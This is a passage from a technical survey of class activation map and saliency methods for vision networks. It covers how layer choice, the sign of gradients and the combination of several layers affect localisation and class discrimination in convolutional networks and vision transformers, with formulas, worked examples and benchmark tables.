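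$$L = S\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}, \qquad S = 1-|L_1-L_2|$$

Where the maps agree, the result is close to the larger value, and where they disagree, it moves towards the average. The formula simplifies to

$$L = \max(L_1,L_2) - \tfrac12 (L_1-L_2)^2$$

For values of 0.9 and 0.5, this gives 0.82, which is closer to the maximum than to the average of 0.7. The fused map is therefore bright almost everywhere either map is bright.

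On ImageNet images with ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM cut Grad-CAM's average drop in confidence from 26.32% to 13.25% and raised the insertion score from 61.19 to 67.12, but its deletion score was slightly worse (19.26 against 18.23, where lower is better). One would expect these scores from a map that covers more of the object without ranking its most important parts any better, so they are not evidence of finer resolution. Fusion-CAM may be useful for showing the whole extent of an object, but it takes about 4.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

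### What a coarse grid can't separate

A map from the last layer explains only the last part of the network, which in ResNet-50 is a single linear layer after the pooling. The map can show that the cells on the cat's head raise the score, but not whether the ears or the whiskers in those cells do so. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which maps from layers closer to the input account for more of the network's computation and are finer, but often localise poorly.

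Averaging the gradients can mislead Grad-CAM even at the last layer. Rao and colleagues built grids with pictures of the same class in two opposite corners and disconnected one picture from the logit. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because both activated the same channels and so received the same weights. Gradient times input did not highlight the disconnected picture, because its gradient was zero. A higher-resolution map would not have fixed Grad-CAM's error.

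Cell size limits how well the map can locate small objects or separate adjacent ones. A cell in ResNet-50's last grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2% of the image. A cup and a spoon in the same cell share one set of activations, so no choice of channel weights can place them at different points within it. Two cups side by side show up as separate bright spots only if there is a darker cell between them, so their peaks must be at least 64 pixels apart, more than a quarter of the image's width.

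The grid pointing game can't reveal this weakness, because each of the four pictures was 224 pixels wide and filled 49 cells of a ResNet's last convolutional layer. Some of the evidence that late layers localise best therefore comes from a test that doesn't penalise coarse cells.

Grad-CAM's accuracy on ResNet-50 falls from 90.4% on VOC to 57.3% on COCO, where many objects are small. CAMERAS recovers 12.6 points of that drop by using larger inputs. Some of the gain may come from the network recognising enlarged objects better, but it is hard to explain unless the 7-by-7 grid was also too coarse to show objects that the last layer could have located.

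## The case for combining several layers

Supporters of combining layers agree that late layers separate classes best. But early layers have much finer grids, with one cell per pixel in VGG-16's first block, so a combined map could take the class from the late layers and the exact position from the early ones.

*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) uses an X-ray of a broken bone to show why a finer map can be useful. The CAM map for "pathological" covered the fracture but also a large area around it. The finer Poly-CAM map picked out the damaged bone surface and the loose fragments, which are the signs of a fracture that a doctor looks for. This is only one image, but a 7-by-7 grid is too coarse to show these details.

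### Making early layers usable

Grad-CAM does badly at early layers because it averages the gradients over the whole grid. The simplest repair is to leave out the averaging. Write $g^k_u$ for the derivative of the logit with respect to $A^k_u$, the activation of channel k at position u. Linear approximation multiplies the two at every position and sums over channels:

$$m_u = \sum_k g^k_u A^k_u$$

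Cai derives the same expression as an approximate Shapley value. In a ReLU network, the values at any layer sum to the logit, apart from bias terms. Maps from different layers therefore divide nearly the same score over different grids, which is a good reason to try combining them.

HiResCAM uses this product at the last convolutional layer. If a single linear layer follows, with a separate weight for every channel and position, the gradients are these weights, so the map adds up exactly to the logit minus its bias. In general, Grad-CAM's weighted sum does so only if each channel has the same weight at every position. HiResCAM doesn't make the grid finer, although the "HiRes" in its name is short for "high-resolution".

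Rebuffi and colleagues arrived at NormGrad by asking how much each position would contribute to changing the network's weights in a training step. They imagine an extra layer that multiplies the activations by an identity matrix and so changes nothing. The gradient with respect to this matrix is a sum over positions, $\sum_u g_u A_u^T$, where $g_u$ and $A_u$ list the gradients and activations of all channels at position u. Each term is a matrix, and NormGrad takes its size as the value of the map. If the extra layer instead multiplies each channel by a factor of 1, each position contributes the vector $g_u \odot A_u$. Adding up its entries gives linear approximation, and taking the length of its positive part gives selective NormGrad:

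$$\text{NormGrad} = \lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert A_u\rVert, \qquad \text{selective NormGrad} = \lVert (g_u \odot A_u)_+\rVert$$

The imaginary layer works well in place of a real one. On 50,000 ImageNet images, NormGrad maps made with and without it had an average correlation of at least 0.94 at every layer tested.

An invented example shows how differently these methods treat an early layer. A patch of fur on a cat and a similar patch on a dog both activate the same two channels with strength 1. For the "cat" logit, the gradients are 5 and −3 on the cat, and 4 and −6 on the dog:

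| Method | Patch on the cat | Patch on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, gradients averaged over both patches | 0 | 0 |
| Linear approximation | 2 | −2 |
| Selective NormGrad | 5 | 4 |
| NormGrad | 8.2 | 10.2 |

Grad-CAM can't distinguish the patches because their activations are the same. Linear approximation separates them clearly. Selective NormGrad leaves only a small difference between them, and NormGrad is brighter on the dog. Using the gradient at each position therefore adds class information to an early map, but removing the sign can remove most of that information.

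### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted reliable maps from every layer, which they could merge from coarse to fine. Their method gives each position its own weight and keeps only positive gradients:

$$M_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_u)\,A^k_u\Big)$$

According to *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023), these weights address the problem that most CAM methods can't be used at shallow layers. Of the two changes from Grad-CAM, the separate weights would be enough to bring in the class information. The other change, clipping, probably makes the map less speckled, since positive and negative contributions in an early layer often nearly cancel.

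LayerCAM starts from the same positive products as selective NormGrad, but adds them up instead of taking the length of the vector. In the example with the two patches, LayerCAM also gives 5 and 4. It is a form of positive aggregation and has the same weakness.

To merge the maps, LayerCAM enlarges them to a common size and takes the highest value at each position. Early maps tend to be faint, so it first strengthens them with

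$$\hat M = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\gamma M}{\max M}\Big)$$

where γ is a constant. Taking the maximum can add detail that the late map lacks, but it can't remove anything. If an early map is bright on an edge in the background, the edge stays.

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, compared LayerCAM with single-layer methods. One task was to assign every pixel of the VOC 2012 training images to a class or to the background. The other was to name the object in an ImageNet picture and draw a box around it. They report the score at the best brightness threshold and the average over all thresholds, in percent:

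| Method | VOC overlap, best threshold | VOC overlap, average | ImageNet boxes, best threshold | ImageNet boxes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.83 | 25.64 | 43.6 | 26.62 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.61 | 26.75 | 45.4 | 28.90 |
| LayerCAM | 54.02 | 26.59 | 47.2 | 27.31 |
| Region-CAM | 60.12 | 38.39 | 51.7 | 35.50 |

LayerCAM beats Grad-CAM on VOC by more than 9 points at the best threshold, but by less than 1 point when averaged over all thresholds. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that different layers are bright in different places, so the merged map has a few very bright points and is faint elsewhere. The map covers the whole object, but only a low threshold shows all of it.

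Region-CAM, their own method, leaves out the activations at first. It sums the positive gradients over the channels of each layer and then over layers:

$$S^c_u = \sum_l \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^{k,l}_u)$$

The method then groups positions with similar activations into ten clusters per layer and replaces each value with the average of its cluster, starting with a late layer and finishing with the first. On VGG-16, the summed gradients alone gave a correct box for 43.1% of the ImageNet pictures, slightly fewer than Grad-CAM. Averaging over clusters raised this to 51.7%.

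Region-CAM's sharp outlines therefore come mainly from the clusters, which Cai and Abhayaratne say are the same for every class. This is not a problem for their purpose, producing training labels for segmentation networks, but it can make the map misleading as an explanation. If the network recognises a sheep by its head, averaging over a cluster that contains the whole sheep spreads the evidence across the animal.

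### Adding maps from every layer

FullGrad adds up contributions from all convolutional layers and from the image itself. It starts from an exact equation. A ReLU network is linear close to a given image, so its logit is the sum of each pixel times its gradient plus each bias times its gradient:

$$S_c = \sum_p x_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p} + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b}$$

A network with one unit, max(2x − 1, 0), outputs 5 when its input is 3. This output is the sum of the input's contribution, 3 × 2 = 6, and the bias's contribution, −1.

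A convolutional layer uses the same bias for a channel at every position, so each position has its own gradient and the products form a map. With $b_l^k$ for the bias of channel k in layer l and $g_l^k$ for the grid of its gradients, FullGrad computes

$$M = \psi\Big(x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\Big) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi\big(b_l^k\, g_l^k\big)$$

The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales the result and enlarges it to the size of the image. With absolute values, the equation that justified the method no longer holds, because 6 and −1 in the small network count as 6 and 1. Apart from the image, FullGrad uses only gradients and biases, as *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) points out. A layer's activations influence its map only indirectly.

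Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, add up ordinary Grad-CAM maps but give each layer its own weight. The name comes from Winsorizing, a statistical technique that caps extreme values. The method works as follows:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map $L_i$ at every convolutional layer i and enlarge all maps to the largest grid.
2. Average the channel weights of each layer. If the average is negative, drop the layer. Otherwise the average is the layer's importance $\Gamma_i$.
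3. Replace every importance above a cap T by T. The user sets the cap as a percentile of the importances.
4. Rescale the importances to lie between 0.1 and 1, and use them as weights in a sum of the maps.

$$\tilde\Gamma_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(\Gamma_i, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}, \qquad M = \sum_i \tilde\Gamma_i\, L_i$$

Suppose four layers have importances of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Without a cap, their weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the last one dominates the map. With a cap of 3, its weight falls to 0.3 and the others stay the same. Users can lower the cap to see more of the early layers or raise it to see more of the late ones. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

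Wall and colleagues tested it on 928 photos from VOC 2012 that each show a single class. The table gives the overlap between map and object (intersection over union) on correctly classified photos:

| Network | Last layer only | Plain average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best cap for each photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG-16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
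| ResNet-50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |

The overlap scores in the last column are too optimistic, because the researchers tried eleven caps on each photo and kept the highest overlap with the true outline, which a user wouldn't have. They say this simulates an expert who adjusts the cap by hand, but an expert who knew the outline wouldn't need the map to find the object.

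With the same cap for every photo, DenseNet121 scored between 0.441 and 0.445, still clearly better than the last layer and slightly better than FullGrad (0.433). But the capping contributes almost nothing. The score was 0.443 at the highest setting, which leaves all importances uncapped, and 0.442 at the lowest, which gives all remaining layers the same weight. The improvement over the plain average must therefore come mostly from dropping layers whose average channel weight is negative.

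A fixed cap might not help on other networks. Wall and colleagues tried it only on DenseNet121, the one network in the table where even a plain average beats the last layer. On that network, choosing the cap for each photo scored 0.023 higher than the best fixed cap. If choosing the cap for each photo adds as much on VGG-16, it accounts for the method's whole lead over the last layer there.

The experiments with polyps in images from inside the bowel provide a better argument for using several layers. With ResNet-50, the last layer's map had an overlap of only 0.081 with the polyps, while the plain average of the layers reached 0.266 and required no choice of cap. With EfficientNet-B0, however, averaging reduced the overlap from 0.342 to 0.179. Including early layers can apparently improve the map when a network's last layer locates objects badly, but it can also make a good map worse.

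The insertion and deletion results were similarly modest. On DenseNet121, Winsor-CAM with a fixed cap had insertion scores of 0.636 to 0.643, compared with 0.623 for Grad-CAM and 0.588 for FullGrad. Its deletion scores were 0.208 to 0.215, compared with 0.242 for Grad-CAM and 0.251 for FullGrad. FullGrad covered the object better than Grad-CAM but was worse at ranking pixels by their effect on the network's prediction.

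### Multiplying instead of adding

A sum can be high because of one very bright map, even if the other map is dark. A product is high only where both maps are reasonably bright. Take four places in a photo: the edge of the object, its interior, an edge in the background and a blank area. (The values are invented.)

| Map | Object edge | Object interior | Background edge | Blank area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
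| Late | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Early | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Equally weighted product | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The equally weighted product, which is the square root of the two values multiplied together, is the only one of the three rules that ranks the object's interior above the background edge. The mean ranks them equally because the late map's advantage for the interior (0.8 − 0.1) equals the early map's advantage for the edge (0.9 − 0.2). The product ranks the interior higher because its ranking depends on ratios: the late map is eight times brighter on the interior than on the edge, while the early map is only four and a half times brighter on the edge than on the interior.

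The drawback of multiplying is that a zero in either map makes the product zero. If the late map is zero on a small second dog, the product omits the dog even if an early map highlights it, whereas a sum can still include it.

In *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021) multiply shallow and deep feature maps to filter out background noise and sharpen boundaries. Their system located 67.15% of ImageNet objects when the network was allowed five guesses, 2.13 percentage points more than the previous best. The system also trains a separate segmentation network on the maps, so the gain can't be attributed to multiplication alone.

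Poly-CAM multiplies maps step by step from the last layer to the first, without using gradients. With $C_l$ for the class activation map at layer l, $P_l$ for the combined map and ↑ for enlargement to the next grid, the rule is

$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = \mathrm{LNorm}(C_l) \odot {\uparrow}P_{l+1}$$

LNorm, a local normalisation, divides each value by the average of the block around it. Suppose a late cell has the value 0.8 and covers four early cells with values 4, 0, 2 and 2. Their average is 2, so LNorm turns them into 2, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, whose average equals the late cell's value. The real method smooths the block averages, so this equality is only approximate. The late map therefore determines how much saliency each block receives, and the early map determines where in the block it goes. When Englebert and colleagues left out the normalisation,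 the maps highlighted only a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks.

The channel weights come from masking the image. For every channel, the researchers measure the class probability when the network sees only the areas where the channel is active, and again when it sees everything else. The best variant of the method uses both measurements:

$$w = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_c(X) + f_c(\text{active areas only}) - f_c(\text{active areas hidden})\big)$$

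The method takes a lot of compute. The five VGG-16 layers it uses have 1,472 channels in total, so it needs almost 3,000 forward passes per image.

On 2,000 ImageNet images, the multi-layer methods did slightly better than Grad-CAM. Zoom-CAM, another method in the comparison, also multiplies gradients and activations at several layers:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
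|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. A low deletion score means little on its own. For example, integrated gradients at the pixels had a deletion score of 0.10 on VGG-16 but an insertion score of only 0.41.

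Englebert and colleagues also measured how Poly-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score changes as it combines more layers. Higher is better. On VGG-16 the difference rose from 0.42 with the last layer alone to 0.46 with all five, and on ResNet-50 it rose from 0.33 to 0.39. Maps from the first layer alone scored 0.26 on VGG-16 and 0.22 on ResNet-50, so early layers are useful only in combination with later ones.

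On ResNet-50, however, a single map from the fourth block scored 0.39, the same as the complete method. By this measure, moving one block earlier, to a 14-by-14 grid, gives ResNet-50 most of the benefit of combining five layers. The multi-layer map may still show finer detail, but that doesn't raise its score.

### Pointing accuracy with combined maps

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the most systematic test of multi-layer aggregation. They took nine saliency methods, computed maps at several depths of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and combined the maps $m_j$ from the different layers with weights $\gamma_j$ that add up to 1:

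$$M = \sum_j \gamma_j\, m_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad M = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

They tried four ways of setting the weights. Uniform weights treat all layers alike. Linear weights grow in equal steps with depth. The other two use their earlier measurements of each layer. Accuracy weights are based on a linear classifier's accuracy, and spread weights on how much average activations vary between images.

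The table gives the pointing accuracy on VOC 2007 for seven of the nine methods. In each entry, the first number is for the best single layer and the second for the best combination, in percent:

| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, difficult images | VGG-16, all images | VGG-16, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
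| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7 → 88.6 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 82.1 → 78.2 | 67.0 → 65.2 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5 → 83.1 | 71.5 → 71.3 | 77.5 → 75.7 | 57.8 → 56.1 |
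| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 → 81.0 | 67.9 → 63.4 | 75.8 → 74.4 | 53.0 → 51.6 |

Of the nine methods, only linear approximation and selective NormGrad improved in all four settings when layers were combined. Linear approximation with combined layers scored highest in every setting, and it gained most on the difficult images, where objects are small and other classes are present. For most other methods, the best combination was worse than the best single layer. The choice of method therefore matters more than whether layers are combined.

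On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's early maps hardly depend on the class, so they make the combined map highlight other objects more. Combining layers helped Grad-CAM slightly on ResNet-50, perhaps because the best weighting gave the early blocks little influence.

The other failures probably have different causes. Guided and excitation backpropagation draw nearly the same map for every class at every layer, so there is little class information to combine. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation compares classes only once, at the top, and every lower map is computed from the result. Its early maps may therefore repeat what the late map shows, with some noise added. NormGrad ignores the sign, so its early maps are bright wherever the score is sensitive.

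Linear approximation and selective NormGrad both do best at the last convolutional layer, so the combination starts from a good map. They also use the gradients at each position separately, so their early maps can contain class information that the late grid blurs. Selective NormGrad also shows that an early layer can be useful even if the method discards negative contributions. But the version that keeps them was better in all four settings, by 0.1 to 4.7 points, so discarding them is evidently not necessary to use the early layers.

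The reported gains are slightly flattering, because Rebuffi and colleagues picked the best of eight combinations (four weightings, added or multiplied) separately for each setting. Their full results make it possible to fix one rule in advance. These are the gains for linear approximation over its best single layer, in percentage points:

| Weighting | ResNet-50, all, added / multiplied | ResNet-50, difficult, added / multiplied | VGG-16, all, added / multiplied | VGG-16, difficult, added / multiplied |
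|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.57 / 0.87 | 1.47 / 1.84 | 0.22 / 0.42 | 2.09 / 2.91 |
| Spread | 0.81 / 1.01 | 1.66 / 1.78 | −3.01 / −2.92 | −7.18 / −6.80 |
| Linear | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.49 | 2.22 / 2.87 |
| Uniform | 0.58 / 0.32 | 1.29 / 0.83 | −0.61 / −0.25 | −0.20 / 0.52 |

Multiplying with accuracy weights helps in every setting, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing a different rule for each one. Including selective NormGrad, multiplying beat adding in 25 of 32 comparisons. The differences are usually below one point, smaller than the example with four places might suggest.

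The weights matter more than the choice between adding and multiplying. Spread weights lower VGG-16's score by about 7 points on the difficult images, because the spread drops in its last two layers and so they get too little weight. Accuracy weights and linear weights, which both increase with depth, always help. This supports the view that the late layers have to supply the class information, with the early layers playing a minor role.

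The pointing game results show that early layers help put the brightest point on the right object, but they can't show that the combined maps are sharper. Enlarging the input, as CAMERAS does, helped more on ResNet-50, where CAMERAS beat combined linear approximation by 5 points on the difficult images, though it was slightly behind on VGG-16.

### Whether the new detail is about the class

Few of the newer schemes come with a direct test of class discrimination. Rebuffi and colleagues report max-min class correlation for maps from single layers but not for the combinations. Khakzar and colleagues measured multi-layer maps and got poor results, but FullGrad and their summed variant of Grad-CAM both take absolute values, which discards the signs. Nobody in these comparisons measured the correlation for combined linear approximation, which keeps the signs and so would be the fairest method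 to test.

Wall and colleagues chose photos with a single class, so their main results can't show whether a map for "cat" avoids a dog in the same photo. Their scores for misclassified photos come closer to testing this. On DenseNet121, the overlap with the labelled object was 0.232 for the last layer and 0.277 for the plain average of all layers. If these maps explain the wrong class that the network predicted, the multi-layer map overlaps more with an object whose class it isn't meant to explain, which could be a sign of weak class discrimination. But a network that labels a photo of a car "boat" may well have mistaken the car itself for a boat, in which case the map should highlight the car.

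Winsor-CAM's layer weighting also raises some concern. As the earlier decomposition of Grad-CAM showed, a layer's average channel weight multiplies its total activation, a picture that differs between classes only in brightness. Winsor-CAM uses this average as the layer's importance, so it favours layers where the shared picture is relatively strong and drops those where it would count negatively. On photos with one object, this should improve the overlap, because the shared picture tends to show whatever stands out.

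Englebert and colleagues checked class specificity by eye. In one photo, Poly-CAM produced clearly different maps for a barn, the mountains behind it and an ox. In another, its maps distinguished a tabby cat from a Persian cat, but two of its three variants failed to separate the carton from the cats. The maps also changed under the parameter randomisation test and lost their class specificity soon after the researchers randomised the first classifier layer. These results are encouraging for the map as a whole, but all of Poly-CAM's channel weights are zero or positive, which again lets image content shared between classes into the early maps.

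The VOC segmentation task in the *Region-CAM* comparison tests class discrimination indirectly. Each pixel is assigned to the class whose map is brightest there, so a method that produced the same map for "cat" and "dog" would lose points on photos that show both. LayerCAM scored 54.02%, compared with 44.83% for Grad-CAM, which suggests that its merged maps keep a useful amount of class information. But many VOC photos contain only one class, and on those a better outline raises the score even if class discrimination is no better.

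Even a perfect result on such tests wouldn't show that the fine detail is about the class. Suppose the background edge in the example with four places belongs to a dog and the blank area is the dog's interior. Use the same early map for both classes and change only the late one:

| Product map | Cat's edge | Cat's interior | Dog's edge | Dog's interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For "cat" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
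| For "dog" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The brightest point moves to the correct animal each time, even though the early map does not depend on the class. Within each animal, the edge is 2.1 times as bright as the interior in both maps. As in Guided Grad-CAM, only the late map separates the classes, and the fine detail depends only on the image. Linear approximation could do better because its early maps depend on the class at every position. Subtracting the coarse part of its "cat" and "dog" maps, as suggested earlier, would show whether it does.

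## Sign and layer choices in transformers

Researchers designed the methods discussed so far mainly for convolutional networks, where the spatial grid shrinks with depth and ReLUs keep activations nonnegative. A plain vision transformer (ViT) has neither property, so the disputes over sign and layer choices take a different form there.

A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. A class token, which belongs to no patch, usually supplies the input to the final classifier. In each layer, an attention step lets every token gather information from all the others. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own attention map, a table of weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how much token i takes from token j. The weights are never negative, and each row sums to 1. A small feed-forward network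 then processes every token separately. Both steps add their results to the tokens instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

### The same grid at every depth

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. To apply saliency methods at its final layer, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. Every earlier layer has the same grid, so adding maps from early layers to a late layer's map can't increase its resolution.

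A finer map requires smaller patches or a method that continues down to the pixels. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patch structure and the attention steps often leave artefacts in pixel-level maps, so many methods stop at the patches. The trade-off between resolution and class discrimination remains in hierarchical transformers such as Swin and PVT, because they shrink their grid in stages, as convolutional networks do. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these networks from plain ViTs.

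In a plain ViT, combining layers also helps account for information that moved between tokens in earlier layers. After the first attention step, a token can contain information from any patch, so the token at the dog's position may contain information about the cat. A map from the last layer shows which tokens the class token attends to in that layer, but not where those tokens' information came from or what information the class token already held from earlier layers.

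"The last layer" is ambiguous in a transformer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that only the class token reaches the classifier, so the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero and an ordinary Grad-CAM map would be blank. Researchers therefore apply Grad-CAM elsewhere, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds versions that use token embeddings, feed-forward outputs, the residual stream or attention maps. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, most Grad-CAM maps for a ViT were nonsense, and the few good ones came from blocks that the reviewers chose separately for each image. A poor Grad-CAM score on a ViT may therefore be due more to how the method was adapted than to keeping the sign.

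The sign of a gradient also means less at a token, because the token's own values can be negative. A value of −2 with a gradient of −3 contributes +6 to the score, and a method that zeroes negative gradients discards this support. Grad-CAM++ has a further problem, because the denominator of its coefficient, 1/(2 + Tg), can come close to zero for positive gradients when the total activation T is negative. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM++ collapses on ViTs, one of the failures Nishankar and colleagues found.

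### Multiplying positive gradients through the layers

Attention weights are never negative, so zeroing negative gradients and zeroing negative products of gradient and weight amount to the same thing. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply the second operation in a method that others call CheferCAM. With H heads and a class score $y_c$, each layer gets the matrix

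$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\Big)^+$$

The method starts with the identity matrix R = I, in which every token depends only on itself, and updates it at each layer from the image upwards:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A\,R$$

The class token's row of the final matrix is the saliency map. Transformer attribution, an earlier method from 2020, has the same structure but multiplies the gradient by an LRP relevance score instead of the attention weight.

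Both methods use positive aggregation over heads instead of channels, zeroing negative products before averaging. Suppose two heads connect the class token to a cat patch and a dog patch. For the class "cat", the products in the two heads are 0.4 and 0 for the cat patch, and 0.3 and −0.5 for the dog patch. The signed averages are 0.2 for the cat and −0.1 for the dog. Zeroing the negative product first gives 0.2 and 0.15, so the dog appears on the "cat" map.

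The multiplication differs from the position-by-position products of earlier methods, because it follows paths between tokens. For two layers, the final matrix is

$$(I+\bar A_2)(I+\bar A_1) = I + \bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_2\bar A_1$$

If a token attends to the cat patch with strength 0.5 in the first layer, and the class token attends to that token with strength 0.2 in the second, the last term adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the cat patch.

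Z-plus maps converge to one pattern because the rule multiplies non-negative matrices, but this result doesn't carry over directly to transformer maps that use gradients at every layer. The z-plus rule uses the chosen class only at the output layer. In these transformer maps, every layer's matrix contains gradients for that class, so the pattern itself can change with the class.

### Adding up layers in LeGrad

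LeGrad, which Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, developed, uses the gradients alone. For each layer l, it averages the tokens and applies the final classifier to this average, which gives a provisional class score $s^l$. The map for patch j is

$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\Big(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,ij}}\Big)^+$$

where L is the number of layers and n the number of patches. In vision-language models such as CLIP, which match images with text, the score measures how well the image fits a prompt such as "a photo of a cat".

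Bousselham and colleagues observe that a few background patches often attract a lot of attention whatever the prompt, and that methods which use the attention weights, such as CheferCAM, show these patches as bright spots. LeGrad leaves out the weights and filters these patches out because their gradients are small. The bright spots resemble the pattern, shared across classes, that activations bring into a Grad-CAM map once its channel weights lose their sign.

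Using only gradients also makes the layers easier to add, because activations vary in scale from layer to layer. Averaging Grad-CAM maps over all layers in the same way raised Grad-CAM's localisation score on a CLIP-type model only from 8.72 to 9.51.

### Segmentation and perturbation results

On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, Transformer attribution maps had a 61.95% overlap with the objects, compared with 55.42% for attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps without gradients, and 40.82% for Grad-CAM. The last block alone scored 59.93%, so multiplying through all the layers added about 2 points. A block near the input scored 39.06% alone.

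With a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, LeGrad had an overlap of 58.66% and CheferCAM 47.47%, both measured at a fixed brightness threshold of 0.5. On average precision, which needs no threshold, LeGrad led by 4 points (82.49 against 78.29) rather than 11, so much of its lead in overlap probably reflects brightness.

Chefer and colleagues also used CheferCAM to outline objects that a detector, DETR, had found in COCO photos. CheferCAM's average precision was 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer attribution and 2.3 for Grad-CAM. Each map has to outline one detected object, so a map that highlights every object would score poorly. But the detector's internal query for an object also contains the object's position, so the maps could differ between objects without containing much evidence about class.

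Perturbation tests work like the deletion test, but they average the network's accuracy along the way and also run in reverse, starting with the least relevant pixels. The table gives results of Bousselham and colleagues for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. In each entry, the first number is for maps of the predicted class and the second for maps of the labelled class:

| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
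|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 53.10 / 53.10 | 20.06 / 20.06 |
| Partial LRP | 50.28 / 50.29 | 19.82 / 19.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.17 / 42.97 | 26.89 / 26.99 |
| CheferCAM | 54.68 / 55.70 | 17.30 / 16.75 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.19 / 55.09 | 17.01 / 16.36 |
| LeGrad | 54.72 / 56.43 | 15.20 / 14.13 |

Chefer and colleagues take the improvement from mapping the labelled class instead of the predicted one as a sign that their maps are class-specific. Rollout, which ignores the class, doesn't improve. The comparison is weak, though, because the two maps are identical whenever the network is right. If the network misclassifies a fifth of the images, LeGrad's gain of 1.71 points corresponds to about 8.5 points on those images. Many of these mistakes may also involve two labels for the same object, in which case the maps for both labels can highlight the same region.

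### Removing the ReLU or the extra layers

Bousselham and colleagues switched LeGrad's two operations on and off in two larger CLIP-type models, explaining the labelled class each time. The first number in each entry is for masking the least relevant pixels first and the second for masking the most relevant first:

| Version | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, signed | 47.81 / 20.80 | 57.57 / 21.73 |
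| Last layer, ReLU | 49.32 / 19.95 | 59.55 / 19.50 |
| All layers, signed | 52.01 / 16.80 | 60.28 / 18.26 |
| All layers, ReLU | 54.48 / 15.23 | 61.72 / 18.26 |

Discarding negative gradients with a ReLU and combining all layers both help, but combining layers helps more. When all layers were used, the ReLU made no difference to ViT-H/14's score for masking the most relevant pixels first.

The best number of layers depends on the model and the test. In a test that removed the least relevant pixels first, the smaller ViT-B/16 did best with a few layers, while the larger models improved with more. In a test of locating objects named in a prompt, all three model sizes improved with more layers until performance levelled off. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that larger models collect information into the class token over more layers.

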